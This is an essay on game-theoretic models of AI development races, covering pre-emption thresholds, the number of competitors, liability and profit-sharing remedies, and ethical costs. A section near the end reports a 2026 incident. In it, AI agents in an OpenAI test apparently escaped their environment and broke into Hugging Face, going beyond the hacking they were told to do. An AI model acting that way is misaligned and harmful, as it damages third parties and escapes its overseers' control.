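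In Tan's AI race, a state cannot protect itself by waiting. If its rival deploys a safe AI, the state loses its independence and has no second strike with which to threaten the winner, a point Hunter Ash also made. If the rival's AI is unsafe, both states suffer the same ruin. In the words of the Lowy Institute article, mutually assured destruction becomes "merely a baseline condition".

The contrast depends partly on what Tan assumes about each rival. He values waiting at zero against a nuclear rival that does not attack, but at −(1 − s)D against an AI rival that deploys as soon as it can. A state that was certain of an imminent nuclear attack would not value waiting at zero either. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in having no second strike, which may well make a peaceful standoff harder to maintain.

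### Developers that think themselves safer

So far, the AI has been equally dangerous whoever deploys it. If a developer believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, D comes back into the calculation, with an unwelcome effect. Let s be the developer's estimate of its own chance of success, and r its estimate of the rival's. With no share for the loser, the advantage of leading over following is now

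sV − I + D(s − r).

The last term is what Tan calls the "saviour premium". It is the harm the developer thinks it would prevent by getting there before someone more careless. The pre-emption threshold becomes

V > (I − D(s − r))/s.

If, in the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, a state gives its own AI a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 per cent, the threshold falls from 20 to 0. The fall from 20 to about 17 occurs because a safer AI is more likely to deliver the prize, and the rest is the saviour premium. The state would deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it to keep the rival from deploying a less safe one. If the catastrophe cost is 1,000, the threshold is −150, so the state would deploy even an AI that was sure to lose it money. The players most afraid of a catastrophe therefore have the most reason to hurry, provided that they also trust themselves more than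 their rivals, so in this version of the model a frightening accident could speed up the race.

A shared catastrophe does deter a player that considers itself the more dangerous of the two, though few developers seem likely to think of themselves that way. Under the same formula, if a state put its own chance of safety at 40 per cent and its rival's at 50 per cent, its threshold would rise from 50 when D is 100 to 275 when D is 1,000.

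If a state's rival is certain to deploy AI, and the state really is safer, going first reduces the danger. But both states can believe they are the safer one. If each rates its own safety at 60 per cent and the other's at 50, they cannot both be right, but both will rush, leaving each less time to make its AI safe. Tan connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", a term that Nick Bostrom and two co-authors introduced for situations in which several people can each act alone. Whoever acts tends to be the most optimistic about the consequences, often mistakenly.

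Tan finds the same reasoning in the public statements of three AI executives. By his account, Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk has presented xAI as a correction to misguided competitors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has described American-led AGI as a hedge against an authoritarian version. These statements show that the argument is common among developers, but not how much it motivates them, since a firm racing for money would find it just as convenient to say.

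### Racing for something of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about companies, but in their model the danger grows as more firms enter, because each firm then puts a larger share of its budget into speed. Firms probably do this because they expect to lose a crowded race, and a firm that loses has wasted what it spent on safety.

The value of winning falls as safety falls. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms above which the firm that achieves AGI can expect to be worse off than if nobody had achieved it, yet the firms still race.

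An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and that doom is worth −100 to every firm. If there are few firms and AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing doom, winning is worth 60 − 40 = 20. If more firms enter and the risk rises to 60 per cent, winning is worth 40 − 60 = −20. Every firm would now prefer that nobody built AGI. But if another firm is going to build it anyway, losing is worth −60, so each firm would still be 40 better off winning. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained the firms' reasoning to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works: "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

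Giving each firm more resources, such as money or computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes doom less likely if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can then put more into safety as well as speed, but more likely if the number is above it. A government that restricted computing power in an industry with only two or three firms might therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

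This model is less bleak than Tan's. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and they may all be better off. A cautious government project could influence private firms in a similar way. Neither would be possible if rivals ignored the danger, so the shared catastrophe does affect how firms race, even though it doesn't keep them from racing.

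It also offers an explanation of why AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A firm that wants a slower race but cannot slow down alone gains from a rule that binds everyone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita concludes that such requests need not be motivated by public spirit. They may also be insincere, since a large firm might welcome rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

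### An unknown danger threshold

Mattias Polborn, who co-wrote that model, had earlier studied a race in which nobody knows where the danger begins. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses the example of people on the Manhattan Project who feared igniting the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any such risk. He later said he would go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

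Polborn considers that precision a fantasy. On any given theory of the explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or it doesn't, so the uncertainty is about whether the physicists have the right theory. They had it wrong in one early hydrogen bomb test, which released two and a half times the predicted energy because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react.

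In the model, each of N players chooses how much freedom, x, to allow its technology. For an AI system, x could measure what the developers let it do on its own. Somewhere there is a critical level, and if any player goes beyond it, everyone suffers a catastrophe. If nobody does, the players compete, and more freedom makes a technology stronger. Player i wins with probability

xᵢ^α/(x₁^α + x₂^α + ... + x_N^α).

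The exponent α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. If α is close to zero, all players have nearly the same chance of winning, and if it is very large, the player with the highest x almost always wins. Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for losing the contest, and v for winning, where v may differ between players. If v is 0.1, a catastrophe is ten times as bad for the player as winning is good.

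The chance of catastrophe depends only on the highest x that any player chooses. A player more cautious than the leader therefore does not reduce the risk and lowers its own chance of winning, so it does better by raising its x to the leader's level. This is Tan's cancellation again, but it applies only to players behind the leader. In any stable outcome without randomised choices, all players choose the same x.

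The catastrophe does hold back a player at the front, by contrast, because moving further would raise the risk for everyone, itself included. An outcome is stable only if no player wants to go further, and the player with the largest prize is the most tempted to do so. That player therefore determines which levels of recklessness are possible for the whole group. If one of five developers is five times as eager to win as the others, all five will be as reckless as if they all shared that eagerness, because the other four will try to keep up even if their priorities differ.

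For this player to stay put, a small increase in x must not be worthwhile. A 1 per cent increase raises its chance of winning by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. If h is the percentage by which the same increase reduces everyone's chance of survival, the player stays put only if

αv(N − 1)/N² ≤ h(1 + v/N).

The left side is the expected gain in prize money. The right side is the drop in the chance of survival multiplied by what a survivor has, which is its life (worth 1) and a one-in-N chance of the prize. As α rises, the left side grows without limit. Beyond some value of α, no level of restraint is stable and every player removes all its restrictions, even if the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe. This result is the best support for the pessimistic view, because it assumes only that a small lead decides the contest, not that a rival will deploy whatever happens.

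If α is lower, moderate restraint can be stable. Complete recklessness is always stable too, because a player surrounded by reckless rivals cannot make itself safer by holding back. Polborn notes an argument that players would naturally settle on the best of the stable outcomes, and would certainly do so if they moved one after another.

### Whether more competitors make the race worse

The factor (N − 1)/N² is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. In a larger field, a small step forward is less likely to change who wins. Each player's loss from a catastrophe hardly changes, because a player that dies loses just as much however many others die too. Polborn therefore finds that a race between two players is the most reckless and that extra players make it safer, as long as no player values the prize more than survival.

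The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the best stable outcome when the prize is a tenth of the cost of catastrophe. The figures follow from Polborn's payoffs if the risk rises in proportion to x.

| Players | Advantage matters moderately (α = 3) | Advantage is nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34.4% |

Polborn's own formula gives lower figures when there are many players (2.6 and 21.1 per cent with ten) because it rules out a gain only from very small increases in x. With many rivals, a player may still gain from a larger increase. The number of players matters much less than how decisive an advantage is. Players who fear a catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win still accept a risk of about 40 per cent when a narrow lead nearly guarantees victory.

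The two models describe different risks, which is why their findings about the number of competitors seem to conflict. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' later model, more firms make the race more dangerous because they divide a fixed pool of resources and put a larger share of it into speed. In Polborn's, restraint carries no direct penalty, each player keeps its full strength however many others there are, and the danger comes from whichever technology has the fewest restrictions.

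Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, takes a third approach, in which every lab adds to the danger. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Labs that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the labs jointly, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

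The shared loss does not cancel out in this model, because each lab counts the danger that its own speed adds. But it counts only its own share of the resulting loss, which is a third when there are three labs. Gan finds that the prize for arriving first explains more of the racing than the neglect of the other two thirds does. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.083, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Impatience and the neglect of other labs' losses would make a lab refuse that month only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the desire to arrive first has to account for the difference.

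Removing the contest for the prize would close over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The figure depends on the order of the calculation, because the prize matters less once each lab counts everyone's losses. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The results therefore show what must be driving such a race, but they aren't evidence that real labs are in one.

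In this model, adding labs makes each lab race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same, because each lab then accounts for a smaller share of it. If every new lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations. Polborn's result differs because in his model a second system adds no danger if it is as unrestricted as the first. That would be true if the danger came from a hidden flaw common to all AI systems above a certain level of capability. If catastrophes are more likely to come from separate accidents at separate labs, each new competitor adds another chance of catastrophe.

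## The view that penalties must fall on the unsafe developer

In Tan's model, the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy because it harms the leader and the follower equally. A loss that falls only on the reckless developer does affect that decision, so it could slow a race that no shared danger would slow. For example, an unsafe project might ruin the firm that ran it, or an outside body might fine the firm. The size of the penalty is hard to set, because an amount that would stop one race might have no effect on another and do harm in a third.

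### A race in which teams copy success

Han and colleagues built their model on evolutionary game theory. Each player follows a strategy and tends to copy whoever is doing better, rather than working out the best choice in advance.

Teams from a population of 100 race in pairs. As before, a careless team saves the safety cost and works s times as fast as a careful one, but with probability p it loses all its earnings in a private setback. In every round, the teams divide the market's income in proportion to their speeds. The team that finishes first wins the prize, and teams that finish together split it.

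Each team compares its average earnings per round with another team's. If the other team earns d more, the first team copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how strongly the difference in earnings affects copying. With β at 0.1, a team has an 88 per cent chance of copying one that earns 20 more and a 12 per cent chance of copying one that earns 20 less.

### Three zones in a short race

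In what Han and colleagues call the early regime, the race is short and the prize is far larger than anything a team earns along the way. Their main example has a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and a market income of 4 a round. A careful team that won alone would average 100 a round from the prize. A careless team with a speed of 1.5 would average 150, provided it had no setback. Market income and the safety cost are small compared with these sums, so the table omits them.

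| Chance of a setback | Both careful | Careful against careless | Careless against careful | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

In the middle row, two careful teams earn 50 each and two careless ones only 30, so everyone would be better off if all were careful. But if half the population is careful and half careless, a careful team averages only 25, because it wins nothing when it meets a careless one. A careless team averages 45, so others copy it and carelessness spreads. With a 90 per cent chance of a setback, the careless average falls to about 11 and care spreads instead. With a 20 per cent chance, carelessness spreads and makes the teams better off, since two careless teams earn 60 each.

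The boundaries between these cases follow from the same payoffs. Two careful teams do better than two careless ones if half the prize at normal speed is worth more than half the prize at speed s, reduced by the chance of a setback:

1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s.

In an evenly mixed population, a careful team wins half the prize against its own kind and nothing against the careless. A careless team wins the whole prize against the careful and half against its own kind. Care therefore spreads if

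1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When the speed advantage s is 1.5, the boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because unsafe development spreads there even though safety would be better for all the teams. The compliance zone is above 78 per cent, where the risk of a private setback is enough to make teams careful without a regulator. The innovation zone is below 33 per cent, where teams earn more by rushing than by being careful. A greater speed advantage raises both boundaries, to 67 and 89 per cent at s = 3.

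The dilemma zone contains two games. A team facing a careful rival no longer gains by being careless once p reaches 1 − 1/(2s), which is 67 per cent for s = 1.5. When p is between 33 and 67 per cent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 67 and 78 per cent it is a stag hunt, but teams that copy success still tend to end up careless, because a careful team loses so much whenever it meets a careless one.

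### How large a fine must be

An imposed penalty can deter carelessness when a team's own risk of a setback is too low to do so. If the chance of a setback is 60 per cent, a careless team's payoff in the mixed population is 20 higher per round than a careful team's, so a fine of more than 20 per round would make care spread. The fine would have to exceed 42.5 if the chance were 40 per cent, but only about 9 if it were 70 per cent.

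In the model, a team caught developing unsafely loses that round's market income. This penalty has almost no effect in a short race, because a team can lose at most 4 a round while competing for a prize worth 150 a round. Fines based on current sales would fail for the same reason if developers cared mainly about winning.

In the innovation zone, a fine that made every team careful would reduce their earnings. With a 20 per cent chance of a setback, each team would earn 50 a round instead of 60. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should first find out which zone a race is in, and that regulation outside the dilemma zone is either useless or harmful.

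That conclusion depends on the model measuring welfare as the developers' average earnings, which leaves out the public. This may be reasonable if a setback means a failed product, but few people would accept a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that could harm them too. In the 20 per cent example, the two teams are together 20 a round better off when both are careless. If their carelessness also caused outsiders an expected harm of more than 20 a round, penalties would do good in the innovation zone as well.

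The innovation zone also exists only because the model measures earnings per round, which makes winning the same prize 1.5 times as fast worth 1.5 times as much. That measure suits a firm that can go straight on to another race. If the prize can be won only once and a few months' delay hardly matters, total earnings are a better measure. Firms would then earn more under mutual care than under mutual carelessness at any risk of a setback, and the dilemma zone would run from 0 to 67 per cent.

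In the model, nobody gets the prize when a careless winner suffers a setback, even though a careful rival is still in the race. This assumption may understate the benefit of care. If the rival could finish and collect the prize, the upper boundary for s = 1.5 would fall from 78 to about 54 per cent, and private setbacks would deter far more rushing. A rival might realistically do so after an accident that bankrupts one laboratory, but not after one that leads governments to close the whole industry.

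When more than two teams compete in a short race, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless team, and one careless team can take the prize from all the others.

### Why a long race reverses the advice

Han and colleagues call a race long when the prize is so distant that teams care more about what they earn along the way. In their example, the race lasts a million rounds, so the prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 a round, while market income is still 4 a round. Detection matters a great deal in such a race, because a careful team takes the whole market in any round in which its careless rival is caught.

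If monitors catch a careless team in 60 per cent of rounds and the team's chance of a setback is 10 per cent, the model's payoffs give these earnings per round, with Team 1's first.

| Long race, strict monitoring | Team 2 is careful | Team 2 is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Team 1 is careful** | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.04, 0.86 |
| **Team 1 is careless** | 0.86, 2.04 | 1.15, 1.15 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which being careful takes the place of defecting. Each team does better by being careful whatever the other does, so both are careful and each earns 1, though each would earn 1.15 if both were careless. If monitors caught careless teams in only 10 per cent of rounds, carelessness would take over and each team would earn about 1.78. Han and colleagues therefore recommend less monitoring and more risk-taking in such a race, the opposite of their advice for the dilemma zone of a short race.

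This calculation also leaves out harm to the public. The advantage of mutual carelessness under strict monitoring is small, and an expected harm to outsiders of 0.3 per round for each pair of teams would cancel it. Even so, a given penalty has very different effects in the two kinds of race. Losing a round's sales deters teams that depend on sales but makes no difference to teams that expect to win everything soon.

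Han and colleagues also ask what happens if a setback hurts every team in the race. In a short race the zones stay the same, probably because a careful team that has lost the race has almost nothing to lose, while the careless winner still loses the prize. In a long race both teams have earnings at stake, and sharing the setback makes them more willing to take risks because a careful team no longer escapes the damage. This supports the view that a penalty deters best when it falls only on the careless team.

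### Sanctions and rewards between teams

Penalties can come from other developers instead of a regulator. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) adds teams that are always careful and that slow down any rival they have seen cutting corners, for example by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it. Punishing takes effort, so it also slows the punisher.

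If punishment reduces both teams' speeds by the same amount, x, punishers prevail over careless teams when the chance of a setback is above roughly

1 − 1/(3s − 2x),

as long as x is smaller than s. The table gives this boundary for s = 1.5.

| Speed lost by each team (x) | Punisher's speed | Offender's speed | Punishers prevail above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 67% |
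| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 33% |

In the last row, the punisher destroys some of its own work to bring its rival to a halt, and punishment then works across the whole dilemma zone. This is surprising because in most models of cooperation, punishment helps only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher. In a short race, however, a careful team that meets a careless one has already lost the prize, so it gives up little by slowing itself further.

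However, punishers do not dominate for long. Once everyone is careful, there is nobody to punish, so careful teams that never punish do just as well and can drift into the majority. Careless teams can then exploit them until punishers return and the cycle repeats.

Sanctions create the opposite problem when punishers can slow their rivals a great deal while losing little themselves. Punishers then win even in the innovation zone, where the teams would have earned more by being careless. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, although the objection about harm to outsiders applies here too.

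Rewards avoid it. Careful teams could speed one another up, for example by exchanging staff or knowledge. If a reward adds g to the recipient's speed and takes a from the giver's, rewarders prevail over careless teams when the chance of a setback is above

1 − (1 + g − a)/(3s).

With g = 3, a = 1.5 and s = 1.5, the boundary falls from 78 to 44 per cent. But a reward helps only if g is larger than a, whereas a sanction can help even when it harms the punisher as much as the offender. Teams that accept rewards without giving any do better than teams that give them, so rewarders stay rare. They still help careful behaviour spread, because they can displace careless teams before careful teams that give no rewards displace the rewarders.

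Han and colleagues suggest rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, because rewards do no damage in the innovation zone. They suggest strong sanctions when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft designs and medical products. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, so this advice would favour rewards. But someone who gives more weight to the harm AI could do to outsiders could reasonably prefer sanctions, because punishing too little would do much more harm than punishing too much.

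### Targeting the best-connected developers

In the races described so far, any team could meet any other. In reality, some developers compete in many markets and others in only a few. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, simulated the same race on networks in which each team competes with and copies only its neighbours.

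Placing the teams on a grid, with four neighbours each, made almost no difference. But on networks where a few hubs have very many connections, unsafe development became rarer in short races across almost the whole range of speeds and risks. Hubs tended to be careful in these races, and their neighbours copied them because hubs earned more.

The simulations also suggest that a regulator can reduce unsafe development by reaching only some teams. Cimpeanu and colleagues forced some teams to be careful permanently, starting with the best-connected ones, or hubs. In the dilemma zone of a short race, converting a small minority of hubs greatly reduced unsafe development across the network. In a long race with a thousand teams, converting the largest hub was usually enough to convert everyone. That would be welcome if the risks were high, but it also suppressed risk-taking when teams would have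 gained from it.

These effects depend on hubs earning more than other teams. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's earnings by its number of connections, as if every connection cost something to maintain, the results were much the same as on the grid. A network of a thousand teams is also a poor model of the race to build the most powerful AI, which involves far fewer developers. The finding seems more relevant to the many firms that build products on that AI and might copy the safety practices of its few suppliers.

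### The liability that stops premature deployment

Tan works out how large a penalty would have to be in a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence. V, I, D and k mean the same as before, but the chance that the AI is safe is now q, because s stands for speed in this section. Suppose that a regulator makes the leader, and only the leader, pay L if its AI turns out to be unsafe. The leader's expected payoff falls by (1 − q)L and the follower's stays the same, so being first is better only when

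V > (I + (1 − q)L)/((1 − 2k)q).

D is still absent from the threshold, but L now deters the leader instead. In the earlier example, with an investment of 10, an even chance of safety and a catastrophe cost of 100, the threshold without liability was 20. A liability of 100 raises it to (10 + 50)/0.5 = 120, which is Tan's survival threshold. A liability of 200 raises it to 220, at which the prize covers both states' losses. Tan's rule is therefore that L should be 2D, the harm to both states, because the leader's own share of the catastrophe does not deter it.

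A larger share for the loser can achieve the same result without any fine. Setting L to zero and solving for the share that raises the threshold to 220 gives

k = (1 − q)D/(I + 2(1 − q)D),

which is 50/110, or about 45 per cent. Smaller shares do much less. The threshold is only 33 when the loser gets 20 per cent and 100 when it gets 40 per cent. If D is 1,000, the required share is 49.5 per cent. A catastrophic risk therefore requires the winner to give away almost half the prize, and with an exactly equal split nobody has any reason to be first.

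Tan recommends combining the two remedies, because a state that expects to lose its independence if it comes second might accept almost any fine. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, the liability needed to reach a threshold of 220 falls from 200 to 90.

Sharing also leaves the two states better off at the threshold. With a 45 per cent share, AI worth 220 leaves both the leader and the follower with zero, so neither would mind if nobody deployed it. With a liability of 200 and no sharing, each state expects to lose 50 whether it leads or follows. Each would prefer a world without AI, but neither can prevent deployment if the other is going to deploy.

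### Sharing the winnings

Tan suggests that developers could divide the prize through a windfall clause, the profit-sharing pledge that Bova and colleagues studied. They find that many firms would benefit from signing, provided that the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. This finding responds to the objection that no firm would sign.

Suppose two firms, with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, will each learn the other's capability. Without a pledge, the formulas give a 23 per cent risk of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each firm, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If both pledge the entire windfall, neither gains anything by beating the other, and both choose complete safety. Each firm's payoff is then 1 minus how bad it considers the donation, as a fraction of how bad it considers a disaster. A firm should therefore sign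 if it considers the donation no more than about 42 per cent as bad as a disaster.

A firm should be willing to give up more when the race is worse. With a maximum capability of 1 and complete enmity, the expected payoff without a pledge is only 0.17, so firms would gain from pledging everything even if they considered the donation 83 per cent as bad as a disaster. In this respect a shared danger helps, because it makes firms more willing to accept a rule that binds all of them.

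Bova and colleagues also find that firms seldom want to abandon the pledge once they learn who is ahead. But the pledge may be hardest to enforce after a firm wins, which is the case it was designed for, because a firm that had built transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

Knowledge may be easier to share than profits, because the leader can hand it over before the race ends. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager studied a bargain based on sharing knowledge, inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises their finding that the leader has an incentive to give the laggard some of its technology in return for leaving the race, if the two are not too close in capability. This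 bargain may therefore be hardest to strike in an evenly matched race, where Roussel and colleagues think the temptation to rush is greatest.

### The price of computing power

Jensen and colleagues study whether a government could make AI safer by changing the price of computing power. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and any developer might cause a disaster that harms all of them.

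The result depends on three numbers. α measures how quickly safety improves as developers spend more computing power on it, β does the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds that it avoids a disaster change by a factor of

2^(α − θβ).

With α and β both at 0.5, this factor is 1.19 when θ is 0.5, so cheap computing power makes AI safer. When θ is 1.5, the factor is 0.84, and cheap computing power makes AI more dangerous. For identical developers, a higher price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on computing power therefore improves safety if danger grows quickly with capability, and reduces it otherwise. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced systems, so a government introducing such a tax would not know which effect it would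 have.

A subsidy for one developer can also help, but only if it is large enough to put that developer so far ahead that it can win and still be safe. A small subsidy may intensify the race and increase the risk. For this reason, supporting a developer that is only slightly more worried about safety than its rivals often makes things worse. Jensen and colleagues warn that even the result for large subsidies assumes a fixed prize. If a developer gains from every improvement in performance, it may keep accelerating after its rivals have given up.

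A price on computing power is a weak substitute for a penalty because careful and careless developers both pay it, but a government can collect it without knowing which developers are careless.

### Whether anyone can collect

A penalty deters a developer only up to the amount the developer can lose. In Tan's example, a firm with assets of 50 that faces a liability of 200 behaves as if the liability were 50, so it deploys AI worth 70 instead of waiting until the AI is worth 220. Tan acknowledges that no company or government could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin, and regards the formula as a reason to demand as much collateral as a developer can afford. The formula is more practical for disasters that people would survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

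If the disaster killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages, so Tan proposes collecting the money in advance. A developer would place it with an independent custodian, or in a catastrophe bond held by a separate legal entity, and would forfeit it for deploying an AI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Tan's formula, by contrast, charges the developer only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. Because the forfeit is certain, it can be smaller. In the example, a forfeit of 100 would have the same effect as a liability of 200 that the developer has a 50 per cent chance of paying.

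This scheme makes liability work much like licensing, and it depends on the certificate being accurate. If inspectors cannot tell a safe AI from an unsafe one, the scheme penalizes developers for lacking a certificate and encourages them to get one, whether or not their AI is safe. Secrecy causes a similar problem for fines, because a regulator that catches one offender in four must fine it four times as much to have the same effect. That again raises the question of whether the offender can pay.

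Penalties are hardest to impose on states, because no regulator has authority over them. Han and colleagues point to treaties on climate, timber and fisheries, where national sovereignty has made it difficult to monitor and enforce compliance. Jensen and colleagues add that a government may deliberately under-regulate its own developers to help them beat foreign rivals. Under Tan's payoffs, if only one of two states imposes a liability of 200, its developers wait until AI is worth 220, while the other state's developers still deploy at 20. The penalty then changes who wins the race, but it makes the world safer only if the state that waited was the more dangerous of the two.

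The case for penalties is therefore strongest within a single country, for accidents that leave both the firm and the courts standing.

### California's suit against OpenAI

An accident of that kind has already led to a lawsuit. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test, but not to attack another company. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the break-in.

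The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI removes safeguards from models during testing and used a test environment with known weaknesses. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

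Bonta's public case against OpenAI is close to the argument for a private cost, which falls on the unsafe developer. He wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026). *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's unsafe experiments.

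Other states have acted too. Alabama had already sent OpenAI a subpoena over the same attack, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida had sued the company over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to the public, including children. The Florida Attorney General's Office accused it of suppressing internal safety warnings in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. When several attorneys general act independently, a careless firm is more likely to be held accountable, which raises the expected penalty even if no single fine is large.

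California's claims rely on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state also has SB 53, a law written for the most advanced AI. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes it as the first law in the country to regulate the developers of such systems. Fortune (2026) reported that its penalties could reach millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February 2026, said it requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their own choosing and be honest about following it.

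Penalties of a few million dollars are unlikely to slow firms that spend billions on development. In the short race that Han and colleagues model, such penalties resemble the loss of one round's sales, which teams ignore when the prize is large enough. SB 53 punishes a firm for breaking or misrepresenting its own plan, so a firm that openly adopts a weak plan and follows it may pay nothing.

The injunction California wants could matter more than the money. A court order that stopped OpenAI from testing dangerous models until it had better safeguards would slow it down, and speed decides a short race. The order would also cover testing, which Tan's scheme would not. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still experimental, so a penalty for deploying AI without a certificate would not have applied to them. To deter accidents like this one, the penalty would have to apply from the testing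 stage.

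## Ethical costs as restraint and as handicap

A penalty deters a developer only if somebody can detect unsafe work and impose the penalty. An ethical cost requires no outside enforcement, because the developer knows what it has done and minds having done it. In principle, such a cost could restrain even a state that answers to no regulator. But it restrains only the players who feel it, and they may be racing against players who do not.

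### Two kinds of ethical cost

A modeller adds an ethical cost to a race game by subtracting a number from a player's payoff. The effect depends on when the player feels the cost. A developer that thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's lives feels it whenever it rushes. A developer that objects only to taking unfair advantage feels it only when it rushes against a rival that is not rushing.

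In the RAND example, rushing is worth 18 to each side before subtracting the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose the shared catastrophe cost is 10 and both sides feel the same ethical cost, e. Rushing against a restrained rival is worthwhile if 18 is greater than 10 + e. A rival that rushes imposes the shared cost anyway, so a side that feels the ethical cost whenever it rushes will rush too only if 18 is greater than e. A side that feels the ethical cost only when it rushes against a restrained rival will always rush if its rival does.

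| Ethical cost to each side | Felt whenever a player rushes | Felt only against a restrained rival |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Both rush | Both rush |
| 8 to 18 | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Above 18 | Both restrain | Stag hunt |

An ethical cost that a player bears for rushing only when its rival does not rush changes behaviour in the same way as a larger shared catastrophe cost, and it never rules out mutual rushing. To hold back a player that expects its rival to rush, the ethical cost must apply whatever the rival does.

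### Doping as a race game

Some of the clearest models of these costs come from sport. In 2004 the economist Kjetil Haugen published a game in which athletes decide, before competing, whether to take a performance-enhancing drug. *Doping in Sport* (Leadbetter, 2020) gives a simplified version with two equally good athletes. The winner gets a prize, W. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one dopes, that athlete is certain to win. Doping has a cost, K, which combines the damage to the athlete's health with the expected penalty.

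Doping raises an athlete's chance of winning by 50 percentage points whatever the rival does, so it pays if

W/2 > K.

Suppose the prize is 100, the damage to health is 20, and the fine is 100 with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. The expected fine is then 10, so K is 20 + 10 = 30.

| Athlete 1's payoff | Athlete 2 stays clean | Athlete 2 dopes |
|---|---|---|
| **Athlete 1 stays clean** | 50 | 0 |
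| **Athlete 1 dopes** | 70 | 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both athletes dope and expect 20 each, although they would have preferred a clean contest worth 50 to each. Leadbetter concludes that widespread doping doesn't show that athletes want to dope, and that blaming their character overlooks the incentives they face.

Only an athlete who dopes bears K, so a large enough K would end doping, just as a large enough private setback ends careless development. But the fine would have to exceed 300, three times the prize, unless the authorities caught dopers more often.

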